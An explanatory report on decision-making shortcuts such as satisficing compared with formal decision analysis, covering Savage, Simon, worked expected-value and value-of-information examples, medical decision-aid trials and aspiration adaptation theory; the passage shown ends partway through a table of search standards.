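# Satisficing, coin flips and expert advice compared with formal decision analysis

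## What counts as a shortcut, and what it is measured against

Satisficing, flipping a coin and following an expert are ways of choosing without first working out what every option is worth. People and organisations both use them, including for choices of home, job and medical treatment. They are usually compared with formal decision analysis, in which the chooser lists the options and their possible outcomes, judges how likely and how valuable each outcome is, and takes the option with the highest value on average. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have argued since the 1950s about when the shorter methods are good enough, and whether they are ever better.

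Suppose Ana has moved to a new city and has two weeks to find a flat. To compare flats by calculation, she writes down how much more than its rent each one would be worth to her every month. She is sure the flat by the park is worth €60 more. The flat above the bakery is worth €200 more if the ovens are quiet at night and €200 less if they aren't, and she puts the chance of quiet at 70%. The *expected value* of an option is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. The bakery flat's expected value is 0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 200 = €80, which is higher than the park flat's €60.

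Ana may dread a year of broken sleep more than those figures reflect. *Expected utility* is calculated the same way, but with each payoff replaced by a number for how much the chooser values it. Suppose she gives 10 to the bakery flat if quiet, 0 to the bakery flat if noisy and 8 to the flat by the park. The bakery flat's expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is lower than the park flat's 8.

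She could have skipped the arithmetic. She could have decided in advance to take the first flat she found under €900 a month and within half an hour of work. She could have visited both flats, found neither clearly better, and tossed a coin. Or she could have asked a letting agent which one to take and followed the advice without asking why.

Each of these three methods leaves something out. The first Ana never sees the flats that come on the market the following week. The coin-tosser uses nothing she knows about the two flats, and the Ana who follows the agent never looks at the reasons. *Heuristic decision making* (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011) treats ignoring part of the information as the defining feature of a heuristic. In this report, a *heuristic* is a simple rule for choosing that ignores some of the available information or options. The word often suggests error because the psychologists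 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used it in the 1970s in their work on mistakes in human judgement. Computer scientists use it without that suggestion, for a fairly simple procedure that finds good answers from incomplete information.

### Five kinds of decision situation

How much a chooser loses by taking a shortcut depends on what they could have known. *Satisficing*, a research survey by Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), sorts decision situations on this basis.

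| Situation | What the chooser can know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | The one outcome that each option will have | Buying the same train ticket from two sellers at different prices |
| Risk | All options, outcomes and probabilities | Betting on a fair roulette wheel |
| Ambiguity | All options and outcomes, but not the probabilities | Betting on red when an urn holds red and black balls in an unknown mix |
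| Uncertainty | Only some of the options or outcomes; nobody can list the rest in advance | Founding a company in an industry that doesn't exist yet |
| Intractability | The full problem, which is too large for any person or machine to find the best answer | Choosing a move in chess |

Many economists use "ambiguity" and "uncertainty" interchangeably, but the difference matters in practice. Under ambiguity, such as when drawing from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls, a person knows that each ball will be red or black and can learn about the mix by drawing a few. A founder faces uncertainty, because they can't list all the possible outcomes in advance.

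Intractability is a separate problem, because it can arise even when no information is hidden. A chess player sees the whole board and knows every rule, but there are around 10<sup>120</sup> possible games, more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe, so nobody can check them all. Programs that beat every human player still search only a tiny fraction of them. Many scheduling and budgeting problems also have too many possible solutions to check, even when all the facts are known.

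Real choices mix these types. Ana treated the bakery flat as a case of risk, but her 70% was a guess and no one had counted how often bakeries are quiet. Her calculation also left out the possibility that the landlord would sell the building in March.

### Savage's picnic

The best-known version of the theory allows for guessed probabilities. In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Leonard Savage (1972) showed how a person with consistent preferences can be treated as maximising expected utility using her own probabilities. She can bet this way on a horse race, even though it has no official odds in the sense that a roulette wheel does. Savage's theory therefore covers ambiguity as well as risk, though he said plainly that it has limits.

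His example is an omelette. Five good eggs are in the bowl, and a sixth, possibly rotten, is still in its shell. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Three acts and two states of the egg make a table of six cells, each holding one consequence, such as a five-egg omelette and a saucer to wash. But the table grows quickly. A dozen eggs, each good or rotten, have 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096 possible states. And to plan for what happens after a disaster, the cook has to split "break into bowl" into "break into bowl and have toast if it goes wrong", "break into bowl and go to a restaurant if it goes wrong", and so on.

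Savage summed up the full method with the proverb "Look before you leap". Taken to its limit, it would require people to choose one policy today, in every detail, for the rest of their lives. He called that "utterly ridiculous", and said nobody can plan even a picnic or play a game of chess this way, however much they shorten the lists of acts and states. People apply the theory by confining their attention to what he called a *small world*, a simplified version of the problem in which they can consider everything before acting.

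Artinger and colleagues cite Savage's picnic as a case of uncertainty, where things may happen that the planner could not have known about. Savage's own reason was the size of the task, which is why he mentions the picnic alongside chess. He explicitly ruled out the regret people might feel when events turned out differently from what they had anticipated. On his account, the picnic is closer to an intractable problem than to an uncertain one. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, extends the limit to surprises such as the financial crisis of 2007–2008, and complains that many of Savage's followers now apply the theory everywhere as if he had never restricted it. A choice can run into either limit, because it is too large to work through or because it is open to events nobody could foresee.

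Savage also admitted that he had no rule for picking a small world. He thought it took judgement and experience, though he believed people mostly agree in practice. The line between calculation and shortcut is therefore less clear than the textbook contrast suggests. Ana's sum covered two flats and one kind of noise, and she had not calculated whether to stop there. The analyst also leaves things out, but she does so at the start, when she draws up the lists, and then works through everything on them.

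### Simon's argument for bounded rationality

Savage started with the ideal method and asked how widely it could be applied, while Herbert Simon's 1955 article *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* started with the person choosing. Simon pointed out that a person who maximises expected value must be able to say exactly what might follow from each option, put a value on every outcome, rank all the outcomes without contradiction and assign probabilities to them. He saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people do this, or could do it, in choices of any complexity.

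Simon's argument relied on a lack of evidence that people follow the textbook procedure, and he knew it. He allowed that people might calculate better unconsciously than consciously, and that his own alternative was based on everyday observation because psychologists at the time knew little about how people choose. But if nobody had shown that people follow the textbook procedure, it was reasonable to ask what other procedure they might be following. He wanted a theory of rational choice built from steps that a creature with limited information and computing power can carry out.

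Herbert Simon suggested several ways to simplify a choice. A chooser can grade outcomes only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. She can examine options one at a time and gather information only about those that look promising. She can also judge things that have no common scale separately. Someone comparing two jobs, for example, can set one standard for salary and another for climate, without deciding how many euros a sunny day is worth. Satisficing, which means searching until an option meets a set standard and then taking it, combines these simplifications.

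Simon used chess to test how much searching satisficing saves. From the middle of a game, the next sixteen moves, eight by each side, can be played in about 10<sup>24</sup> legal ways. In two positions, he looked for a line leading to a clearly won position instead of the best line, and had to examine fewer than 100 variations. He noted that this works only if a good share of won positions also look won to the player.

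An economist could reply that people can still maximise if they take the time and trouble of searching into account. Simon answered that people generally don't know how much time and trouble further search would take, or what they would gain from it. Many economists have never accepted this answer.

A second article, in 1956, added the role of the environment. Simon imagined a simple creature that needs food and can see only a few steps ahead. It wanders until food comes into view, then walks over and eats. If food is common enough for the time the creature can go without a meal, it will very probably survive without using a scale of values or probabilities. In a desert, the same creature would starve. Simon first used the word "satisfice" in this article. Miłkowski (2016) stresses in *Models of Environment* that the structure of the environment was among the most important parts of Simon's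 thinking about limited rationality. The term *bounded rationality*, which followed in 1957, covers both choosing sensibly with limited time, information and computing power, and the study of how people do it.

### What people do, what works and what is rational

Simon's claim that people don't maximise is about behaviour. It doesn't settle whether they would do better by maximising, or whether they are unreasonable not to. Arguments about shortcuts often confuse these questions, so it helps to separate them.

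The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* draws a comparison with arithmetic. Psychologists study how children actually add. Teachers work out how best to teach addition, and the best method differs between a six-year-old and an adult. The axioms of arithmetic determine whether a sum is correct, but they are not a suitable way to teach a six-year-old.

The first question, what people do, is hard to settle because different procedures can lead to the same choice. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists should judge a theory by its predictions and needn't worry whether its assumptions are realistic. On that view, economists can say that Ana chooses *as if* she maximised, provided the prediction about her flat is correct. Simon wanted to know how people reached their choices. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, he was still complaining that the study of actual decision making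 was weak and backward, and that economists had left most of it to sociologists, psychologists and political scientists.

We can judge whether a method works only in relation to a particular goal and setting. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier insist that we need evidence to know how well a heuristic performs in an uncertain world, and that we can't infer this from the fact that it skips information.

As for what is rational, decision theorists have a standard answer, and it concerns consistency. In the version that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave in 1944, a person's preferences among gambles must meet three conditions:

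- *Ordering.* She can compare any two gambles, and her comparisons never run in a circle.
- *Continuity.* If she ranks P above Q and Q above R, some mixture of P and R is exactly as good to her as Q.
- *Independence.* If she prefers P to Q, she still does when someone mixes the same third gamble into both, in the same proportion.

Anyone who meets all three chooses as though she were maximising p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …, where each p is the probability of an outcome x and u(x) is its utility to her. This sum is expected utility again, now derived from the pattern of her preferences.

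Consistency is worth having, but it doesn't guarantee good results. Binmore describes a gambler who feels lucky and loses her money at roulette, even though her bets satisfy Savage's axioms, because the probabilities she consistently uses have nothing to do with the wheel. Physicists use both quantum mechanics and relativity, which contradict each other where they overlap, because each predicts so well in its own domain. So "irrational" can mean that someone's choices are inconsistent with one another or that they turn out badly, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The rival schools of bounded rationality disagree largely over which should count.

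### Five yardsticks

Researchers have measured how well shortcuts work in at least five ways. *Payoff* is what the chooser gets, in money or some other good. It is most informative as an average over many choices, since Ana may just be lucky with one flat. *Predictive accuracy* is how often a rule gets the facts right. The fair way to measure it is an *out-of-sample test*, which tries the rule on cases that nobody used to build it. *Satisfaction* is how content the chooser feels afterwards. *Time spent* is the hours and effort that go into choosing. *Fairness* is whether each person affected by the choice had a proper chance, and whether the chooser treated like cases alike.

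A less accurate rule can have a better payoff. Suppose a bank handles 1,000 card payments, of which 20 are fraudulent. A rule that calls every payment honest is right 98% of the time but catches no fraud. A second rule flags all 20 frauds and also 40 honest payments, so it is right only 96% of the time. The bank should prefer the second rule if a missed fraud costs more than twice as much as a false alarm.

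Small changes in the goal can have the same effect. Suppose options turn up one by one and the chooser can't go back to an earlier one. Artinger and colleagues report that someone who wants the best chance of getting the single best option should look at more options before committing than someone who wants a good option on average. A researcher who scores people on the first goal will find that they stop too early, but some of them may have been pursuing the second.

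Fairness can conflict with payoff more obviously. A landlord with ten applicants for one flat could draw lots, which gives everyone the same chance and takes a minute. But she would give up whatever she could have learned from their references about who will pay the rent.

Under risk, an analyst can work out the best available choice and measure exactly how far a shortcut falls short of it. Under uncertainty, or when a problem is intractable, she has no best answer to compare the shortcut with, so she can only run several methods on the same cases and see which does better. A heuristic that does best in one environment may do worse than other methods in another. Gigerenzer and his colleagues call the fit between a heuristic and its environment *ecological rationality*.

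## Formal decision analysis, step by step

In 1772 Benjamin Franklin described an early version of formal decision analysis to the chemist Joseph Priestley, who was unsure about a job offer. He advised Priestley to divide a sheet of paper into two columns, one for reasons in favor and one for reasons against. Priestley would then spend three or four days adding reasons as they occurred to him, judge how much each one weighed, and strike out reasons on opposite sides that balanced each other. The reasons that remained would show him which way to go.

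Franklin's list has no probabilities. Howard Raiffa and his colleagues at Harvard added them around 1960 by applying personal probabilities of Savage's kind to business problems. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, named the field in 1966. In 1976, Ralph Keeney and Raiffa set out methods for choices in which several aims conflict, such as cost and safety. Smith and von Winterfeldt (2004), in *Decision Analysis in Management Science*, describe the purpose of decision analysis as helping people decide better by using models of ideal choice, while bearing in mind the limits of human judgement. They expect a typical model to contain approximations and shortcuts of its own.

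Jack Dowie, a professor of health impact analysis, described two features of formal decision analysis in a commentary on a medical trial, Montgomery, Fahey and Peters (2003), *A factorial randomised controlled trial of decision analysis and an information video*. The analyst maps out what could follow from each option before asking what evidence she needs, rather than starting from the evidence she already has. She also keeps judgements about how likely the outcomes are separate from judgements about what the person wants until the final calculation.

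### Working through a product launch

Marta runs a small company that has designed a coffee grinder, and she has to decide whether to put it on the market. She frames the choice, lists her options, draws a decision tree, judges the probabilities and values, calculates an answer, and tests how much it depends on her guesses.

Framing means settling what the decision is, who makes it, by when, and what counts as a good result. Marta asks whether to launch the grinder this autumn, and she will judge the result by the profit or loss over two years. Asking how to make the launch a success would have assumed that she should launch. Her options are to launch or to do nothing, and she lists the second because the launch has to do better than it.

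The next step is to draw a decision tree. A University of Glasgow glossary gives the usual notation, with squares for decisions, circles for chance events and triangles or rectangles for final outcomes, arranged in the order they are likely to occur. Marta's tree starts with a square. The branch for not launching ends in a triangle worth €0. The branch for launching leads to a circle, where the grinder either succeeds and gains €200,000 or fails and loses €100,000. The actual profit could fall anywhere between or outside these figures, but Marta uses only two outcomes to keep the tree small.

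Marta has to define success before she can give it a probability. SmartOrg's textbook *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (2021) has readers put their definitions through a clairvoyance test, in which they imagine a clairvoyant who sees the future perfectly but can't guess what they meant. The clairvoyant could not tell Marta whether the grinder will "do well", but could tell her whether it will sell 10,000 units by the end of next year. Marta looks at how similar products have sold and puts the chance of reaching that figure at 0.4. The probabilities at a circle must add up to 1, so the chance of failure is 0.6.

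She can now work back from the ends of the tree to the square:

- *Launch:* 0.4 × €200,000 − 0.6 × €100,000 = €80,000 − €60,000 = €20,000
- *Don't launch:* €0

Launching has the higher expected value, €20,000. This is the average Marta would earn per launch if she could make the same bet many times.

A loss of €100,000 might close Marta's company. If so, she should work with utilities instead of euros, which an analyst can find with a *standard gamble*. He asks her to compare not launching with a bet that either gains €200,000 or loses €100,000, and he varies the probability of the gain until she has no preference. Someone who cared only about the average would have no preference at a probability of one in three. If Marta reaches that point at 0.5, and the gain has a utility of 1 and the loss a utility of 0, then not launching has a utility of 0.5. Launching, with a 0.4 probability of the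 gain, has a utility of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. If she is this cautious, she shouldn't launch, even though the launch has a positive expected value. The rest of the example assumes that she can bear the loss and cares only about the average.

The last step is to change the inputs and see when the answer changes. With these payoffs, launching breaks even when the chance of success is one in three, which is only slightly below Marta's estimate of 0.4. At 0.3, the expected value is −€10,000. Launching would also stop being worthwhile if the gain fell below €150,000 or the loss rose above about €133,000. Marta is more certain of the payoffs than of the probability, so any further effort should go into learning whether the grinder will sell.

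### What a survey would be worth

The *value of information* is how much a piece of evidence raises the expected value of the choice that follows it. Marta can calculate this value before she has the evidence and use it to decide whether to pay for the evidence.

She first calculates what perfect information would be worth. Suppose someone could tell her for certain whether the grinder would succeed. With probability 0.4 she would hear that it will, launch it and gain €200,000. With probability 0.6 she would hear that it won't, and stay out at no cost. The expected value is 0.4 × €200,000 + 0.6 × €0 = €80,000. Without the information it was €20,000, so perfect information is worth €60,000. A survey, consultant or trial run that only provides information about the grinder's chances can't be worth more than that, so she can reject a €70,000 quote for one.

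A market research firm offers a survey that comes out favourable for 80% of products that would succeed and unfavourable for 80% of products that would fail. We can see what this means by imagining 100 products with the same prospects as the grinder.

| | Favourable survey | Unfavourable survey | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would succeed | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Would fail | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 44 | 56 | 100 |

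After a favourable survey, the chance of success is 32 in 44, or about 73%. (Many people would say 80%, which is the chance of a favourable survey given a good product, and a different thing.) Launching then has an expected value of about €118,000. After an unfavourable survey, the chance of success is 8 in 56, or about 14%, and launching would lose about €57,000 on average. So Marta should launch if the survey is favourable and stay out if it isn't. Over the 100 products, this policy gains €200,000 on 32 of them, loses €100,000 on 12 and earns nothing on the other 56:

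(32 × €200,000 − 12 × €100,000) ÷ 100 = €52,000

That is €32,000 more than the €20,000 she expects from launching without a survey. She should buy the survey if its price plus what she would lose by waiting for it is less than €32,000.

The survey has value only because it could change Marta's decision. If it were right just 55% of the time, the grinder would still be worth launching after an unfavourable result, so she would launch whatever the survey showed and it would be worth nothing to her. With these payoffs and a 0.4 chance of success, the survey has to be right more than about 57% of the time to be worth anything.

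The value also depends on Marta's own estimate of the grinder's chances. In the next table, the survey is again right 80% of the time.

| Chance of success | Launch without a survey | Survey first, launch if favourable | Value of the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −€40,000, so stay out | €16,000 | €16,000 |
| 30% | −€10,000, so stay out | €34,000 | €34,000 |
| 40% | €20,000 | €52,000 | €32,000 |
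| 50% | €50,000 | €70,000 | €20,000 |
| 60% | €80,000 | €88,000 | €8,000 |

Suppose Marta believes the chance is 40% and her finance director believes it is 30%, and they disagree about whether to launch today. A €15,000 survey is worth buying on either estimate, so they can order it without agreeing on the probability. Analysis often helps by showing which disagreements matter for the next step.

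### How analyses go wrong

The arithmetic in Marta's case is easy to check, but mistakes in the lists and estimates behind it are harder to see because the calculation still produces a result when its inputs are wrong.

*Missing options.* Suppose a larger manufacturer would pay €40,000 for the design. That is more than the expected value of launching outright (€20,000) or of buying the survey first (€37,000 after its €15,000 price). Marta could refine her probabilities for a month without discovering this option. A list may be incomplete if it contains only "yes" and "no", if every option is a version of the same plan, or if an outsider who hears about the problem suggests something new within minutes.

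People also leave outcomes out of decision trees, and a tidy tree can seem complete even when some are missing. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might not start. When the researchers left out several major causes, people gave only slightly more probability to "all other problems", though that heading now included the missing causes.

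Probability estimates can be overconfident, as Raiffa himself helped to document. He and Marc Alpert asked students factual questions and had them give ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answers. About 40% of the answers fell outside the ranges, instead of the expected 2%. Detecting overconfidence takes a record of many forecasts, because a product with a 40% chance of success will usually fail anyway. If only a quarter of the products that Marta rated at 40% succeeded, then 25% is the better figure for the grinder, and launching it has an expected value of −€25,000.

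Even a forecaster who doesn't generally overrate things will, on average, be disappointed by the options she picks. Suppose two products are each worth €20,000, and her estimate of each is equally likely to be €10,000 too high or too low, independently of the other. She picks the one with the higher estimate. Three times in four at least one estimate is too high, so the estimate for her pick averages 0.75 × €30,000 + 0.25 × €10,000 = €25,000, which is €5,000 more than she will earn. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. It gets worse with more options and less reliable estimates. Statistical models that fit a small sample too closely have a similar fault, because they reproduce chance features of the sample that may not recur.

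People's answers can change with the wording of a question. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When one programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When it was described as letting 400 people die, 22% did. If an analyst takes values from such answers, her results will depend on how she worded the questions. She can check for this by asking for the same quantity in two ways. If Marta puts the chance of success at 40% on Monday and the chance of failure at 70% on Friday, her estimate of success has fallen to 30%. The break-even point lies between the two estimates, so they favour different choices.

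Decision analysis can be used to justify a choice already made. Marta may have promised the launch to her staff in the spring, and she then needs only to write a probability of 0.4 where she might have written 0.3. Signs of this are that the estimates move in one direction from draft to draft, the analysis begins after the announcement, and nobody can name a result that would have stopped the project. *Management for Doctors*, a 1995 article in the BMJ, lists among the method's merits that it gives managers "a powerful means to defend" a decision. That is fair when the analysis helped to make the decision, but the analysis is equally useful for defending a decision it didn't help to make. Writing down beforehand which result would lead to which choice, and getting the probabilities from someone who has no stake in the answer, gives some protection.

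### Does analysis improve results?

If Marta's figures are right, the option with the highest expected value does best on average by definition. We need evidence to tell whether real people's figures are good enough. The most direct test would take similar people facing similar choices, have only some of them analyse their options formally, and compare the outcomes.

Such a test needs a large sample because chance strongly affects the results. Suppose researchers wanted to confirm that Marta's survey works by comparing companies that launch at once with companies that survey first. The survey more than doubles the expected value, from €20,000 to €52,000 before its cost. But each launch ends in a large gain or a large loss, so the researchers would need about 250 companies in each group to meet the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level). Banks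 and Gamblin (2022), in *Successful everyday decision making*, note that decision analysts often don't follow up their cases, because they work on big single decisions in which a good choice can turn out badly through bad luck.

#### Trials in medicine

Medicine has the best comparisons because doctors see many patients facing the same choice. In the 2003 trial, Montgomery and colleagues studied 217 people in south-west England with newly diagnosed high blood pressure and randomly assigned about half of them to an hour-long session of decision analysis. In the session, patients rated the possible outcomes by the standard gamble, and a computer combined the ratings with each patient's own risk of heart disease and stroke. Each patient took home a sheet showing whether drug treatment or no treatment had the higher expected utility.

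The researchers then measured *decisional conflict*, a score from 0 to 100 for how unsure, uninformed, unclear or unsupported people feel when making a choice. It averaged 27.6 among patients assigned to the analysis and 38.9 among the others. The analysis group also answered more questions about high blood pressure correctly, 73% against 67%. Yet doctors prescribed the drugs at about the same rate in both groups. Half the patients in each group also received a video and a leaflet. These alone improved knowledge at least as much as the analysis did, but reduced decisional conflict less.

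*Two decision aids for mode of delivery among women with previous caesarean* (Montgomery, Emmett and colleagues, 2007) reports a larger trial. The researchers randomised 742 pregnant women to usual care, to a computer program that described the possible outcomes and their probabilities, or to a program that also used the woman's own values to recommend a mode of delivery. Information alone lowered decisional conflict by 6.2 points compared with usual care, and decision analysis lowered it by 4.0. In the analysis group, 37% of women gave birth vaginally, compared with 30% under usual care. That difference could be a real effect, but the range of uncertainty includes no effect. These results suggest that the women's decisional conflict fell mainly because of the information, and they don't show that the calculation added any benefit.

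In a commentary on the 2003 trial, Dowie questioned whether peace of mind was the right thing to measure. He doubted that less conflict is always good. That doubt is reasonable, because a patient who has just learned that her choice is a close one ought to feel torn. Lumivero's *Analysis Placebo*, an article on a software company's website, complains more broadly that many popular methods "confuse feeling better with doing better". Dowie also thought that critics are unfair when they list the flaws of decision analysis against a perfect method, since the real alternatives are clinical judgement and evidence-based guidelines as doctors actually use them. He argued that patients who want an explicit calculation should be able to have one, whatever the average patient scores on a questionnaire.

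The largest body of evidence concerns *patient decision aids*, which are leaflets, videos and web pages that state the decision, describe the benefits and harms of each option, and help people work out what matters most to them. These aids cover the early steps of decision analysis but need not calculate anything. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) combined 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions. It is the latest version of a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical trials, and it compares the aids with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing.

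| Measure | Effect of a decision aid compared with usual care | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher | 107 |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 94% more likely | 25 |
| Choice that fits the person's informed values | 75% more likely | 21 |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 28% less likely | 21 |
| Regret about the decision | No clear difference | 22 |

The aids' effect on how well choices fit people's values comes closest to a measure of better decisions. The reviewers have only moderate confidence in this effect, and Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health* explains that few of the trials reported on it. Using an aid during a consultation added only about a minute and a half.

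All 209 trials compare people who had structured help with people who had usual care, so they show whether such help changes anything, but not whether it improves health. According to a summary of the review in NZ Doctor, a medical newspaper, no study measured health outcomes linked to what patients preferred. Most people would say that a patient who knows the risks of surgery and picks the option that suits her values has chosen well, but researchers have yet to check whether such patients are better off two years later.

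#### Everyday decisions

Banks and Gamblin asked people how their choices turned out. In three online experiments, with 278, 230 and 205 participants, each person named a real decision they were facing and two options for it. Food and jobs were the most common topics. Participants listed up to six attributes that might influence the choice, then rated how good or bad each attribute was and how likely it was to occur under each option. For each option, the researchers multiplied each attribute's value by its likelihood and added the products to get a simple *multiattribute utility*, which is related to expected utility. They also calculated simpler scores, including one that ignored the likelihoods, and a score based on how people rated the first thoughts and images that each option brought to mind.

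In the third experiment, the researchers followed up a week later and asked the 175 people who had by then made a valid choice how satisfied they were with it. The full score for the chosen and rejected options accounted for 8.4% of the differences in satisfaction between people. The score without likelihoods accounted for 7.9%, and the score based on first thoughts accounted for 15.0%. The full score and first thoughts together accounted for 21.8%. The researchers suggest that the full score and the score without likelihoods may have performed similarly because most people listed things they thought likely to happen, so multiplying by the likelihood barely changed the totals. People who did better on tests of numeracy and reflective thinking were no more satisfied with their decisions than others.

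The experiments tested how well different scores predict satisfaction, not whether analysing a decision helps. A full multiattribute score forecasts satisfaction no better than a cruder one, and people's first thoughts carry information that the list of attributes misses. The researchers calculated the scores, and participants in the one-week study did not see a summary of their own ratings or choose by them. Everyone in that study listed both attributes and first thoughts, so there was no comparison group that simply decided. The first experiment did include a control group who only reflected on their choice, but the paper uses it to test how well people's overall ratings predicted their choices and satisfaction. It doesn't report whether the people who listed attributes ended up more satisfied than those who didn't. A week is also a short time to judge a new job or a move.

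#### A billion dollars at Kodak

The best-known estimate of the value of decision analysis to a business comes from Eastman Kodak, the film and camera company. In *The value of decision analysis at Eastman Kodak Company, 1990-1999*, Clemen and Kwit (2001) used the company's records to estimate that decision analysis had contributed around a billion dollars over the decade. They also credited it with benefits that are harder to measure in dollars, such as more careful thinking about alternatives and a better understanding of risk.

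They remark that organisations struggle to document the value of analysis because each project happens only once. Their own estimate has the same problem, because nobody could observe what Kodak would have done without the analyses or how that would have turned out. The study has no comparison group of similar decisions that managers made unaided, so the billion dollars is an informed estimate by people who knew the projects, at one company that had chosen to invest in the method. Kodak's bankruptcy in 2012 doesn't refute the estimate, because the company might have done even worse without the analyses.

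## How to satisfice: setting a standard and stopping

Marta could list her options before she compared them. Someone selling a house or looking for a flat usually can't, because offers arrive one at a time and a good one may be gone before the next appears. Satisficing suits choices like these. Artinger and colleagues reduce the basic procedure to three steps:

1. Set an aspiration level, the standard an option must meet.
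2. Look at options until one meets the level, and take it.
3. If nothing has met the level within a fixed time, change it by a fixed amount and go back to step 2.

Ana has two weeks to find a flat. She might start by looking only for flats that rent for up to €900 a month and are within half an hour of work. If she finds nothing in five days, she could raise her rent limit to €950, then raise it again five days later. She has to decide what limits to start with, how long to keep them and how much to relax them, but she doesn't need to estimate any probabilities to do this.

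Simon gave the example of a man selling a house who regards any price above $15,000 as satisfactory. The seller uses this standard to decide when to stop looking for offers. Simon asked why the seller should treat $16,000 and $25,000 alike when $25,000 is better. One answer was that he may never have both offers in hand, because he must accept or refuse each one before he hears the next. If several good offers arrive on the same day, he takes the highest, so satisficing in this sense doesn't mean settling for the worse of two known options.

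A searcher who finds nothing good enough can look in more places instead of lowering the standard. Ana, for example, could add another neighbourhood. Simon thought that more persistent people would rely more on widening the search and less on lowering the standard. He also expected standards to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find.

For choices that recur, a simple formula can do the adjusting. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021) uses this one for managers who look for ways to improve performance:

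new level = α × latest change in performance + (1 − α) × old level

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the level moves. With α at 0.25, a manager who wanted an 8% improvement and got 4% would next look for 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 8 = 7%. After a run of declines, the level can fall below zero, and the manager will then accept a change she expects to make things worse.

### Several standards at once

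Ana's standard has two parts, rent and travel time, and she checks each separately. A flat at €870 and 25 minutes passes. One at €930 and 20 minutes fails at first but passes once she raises her rent limit to €950. One at €980 and 40 minutes fails under both limits.

Separate standards can rule out good options. A flat that rents for €905 a month and is five minutes from work fails Ana's original test, though most people would pay an extra €5 a month to save 25 minutes on every journey. Ana also needs some way to decide which standard to relax.

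The economist Reinhard Selten worked on that problem for decades, starting with a 1962 paper on firms written with Heinz Sauermann. His answer, *aspiration adaptation theory*, is for people with several goals that they can't convert into one another. The chooser divides each goal into steps and holds a current level for each. She doesn't know in advance which combinations of levels she can reach, but she can find out about any one of them, as a chief executive can by asking her departments. Selten (2011), in *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements*, describes how she proceeds:

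- If she can't reach her current levels, she lowers one goal, the *retreat variable*, by one step, and repeats this until she can.
- If she can reach them, she tries to raise the most urgent goal by one step. If that is impossible, she tries the next most urgent.
- When she can reach her levels but can't raise any of them, she stops and carries out the plan.

Suppose Marta's company also sells a kettle, and she sets yearly targets for its profit and market share. The table shows which combinations of the two are possible. Marta doesn't have the table, and learns about one combination at a time by asking her staff.

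| Market share | Highest profit possible with that share |
|---|---|
| 3% | €60,000 |
| 4% | €50,000 |
| 5% | €40,000 |
| 6% | €20,000 |

She starts with targets of €30,000 in profit and a 4% market share, which her staff say they can achieve. Profit is more urgent to her until it reaches €40,000, and market share is more urgent after that. So she raises the profit target to €40,000 and then the share target to 5%. From there she can reach neither a 6% share nor €50,000 in profit, so she stops.

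If she had started from €60,000 and 5%, she would have had to retreat. If market share is her retreat variable, she lowers it to 4%, finds that she still can't meet both goals, and lowers it to 3%. She can't improve on €60,000 and 3%, so she stops there instead. At both stopping points she could gain on one goal only by giving up some of the other, and the theory doesn't rank the two points. Where she ends up depends on where she began, because she never said what a point of market share is worth.

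The theory also doesn't require probabilities. In one of Selten's experiments, participants ran a financial firm that might face a crisis, and one goal they could set was the highest default rate the firm could survive. To choose a level, they only had to decide which crises were worth preparing for. Marta could likewise require that her company be able to survive eight months without a sale.

Lowering standards one step at a time can lead to accepting a disastrous option, because nothing in the original version of the theory stops the standards from falling. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models*, which applies the theory to software that approves or blocks actions on computer systems. They add a minimum for each goal, and the software refuses every option if none meets all the minimums. Ana could do the same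 by deciding now that she will stay with a friend rather than pay more than €1,100.

### The best standard when the offers are known

A searcher still has to decide how high to set the standard. If she knows what offers to expect and what it costs to look, she can calculate the best standard.

Suppose offers are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, each costs 2 to see, and there is no limit on how many she can see. She holds an offer of *r* and wonders whether to look at one more. The chance that the next offer is higher is (100 − r)/100. If it is higher, it is higher by (100 − r)/2 on average. One more look is therefore worth

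(100 − r)/100 × (100 − r)/2 = (100 − r)²/200

With 50 in hand, another look is worth 12.5, much more than the 2 it costs. With 90 in hand it is worth only 0.5. The best standard is the point where the gain equals the cost:

(100 − r)²/200 = 2, so (100 − r)² = 400 and r = 80

She should take the first offer of 80 or more. One offer in five is that good, so she will see five on average and spend 10. The offer she accepts will average 90, which leaves her with 80. This equals her standard because, at the best standard, an offer that only just qualifies is worth exactly as much as continuing to search. Simon reached the same conclusion for the house seller, whose best acceptance price on any day is the amount he can expect to get if he doesn't sell that day.

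The best standard falls as looking becomes more expensive, from 90 at a cost of 0.5 per offer to 60 at a cost of 8.

The next table shows what happens to a searcher who picks some other standard while each offer still costs 2.

| Standard | Offers seen, on average | Average offer accepted | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 75 | 71 |
| 65 | 2.9 | 82.5 | 76.8 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 90 | 10 | 95 | 75 |
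| 95 | 20 | 97.5 | 57.5 |
| 98 | 50 | 99 | −1 |

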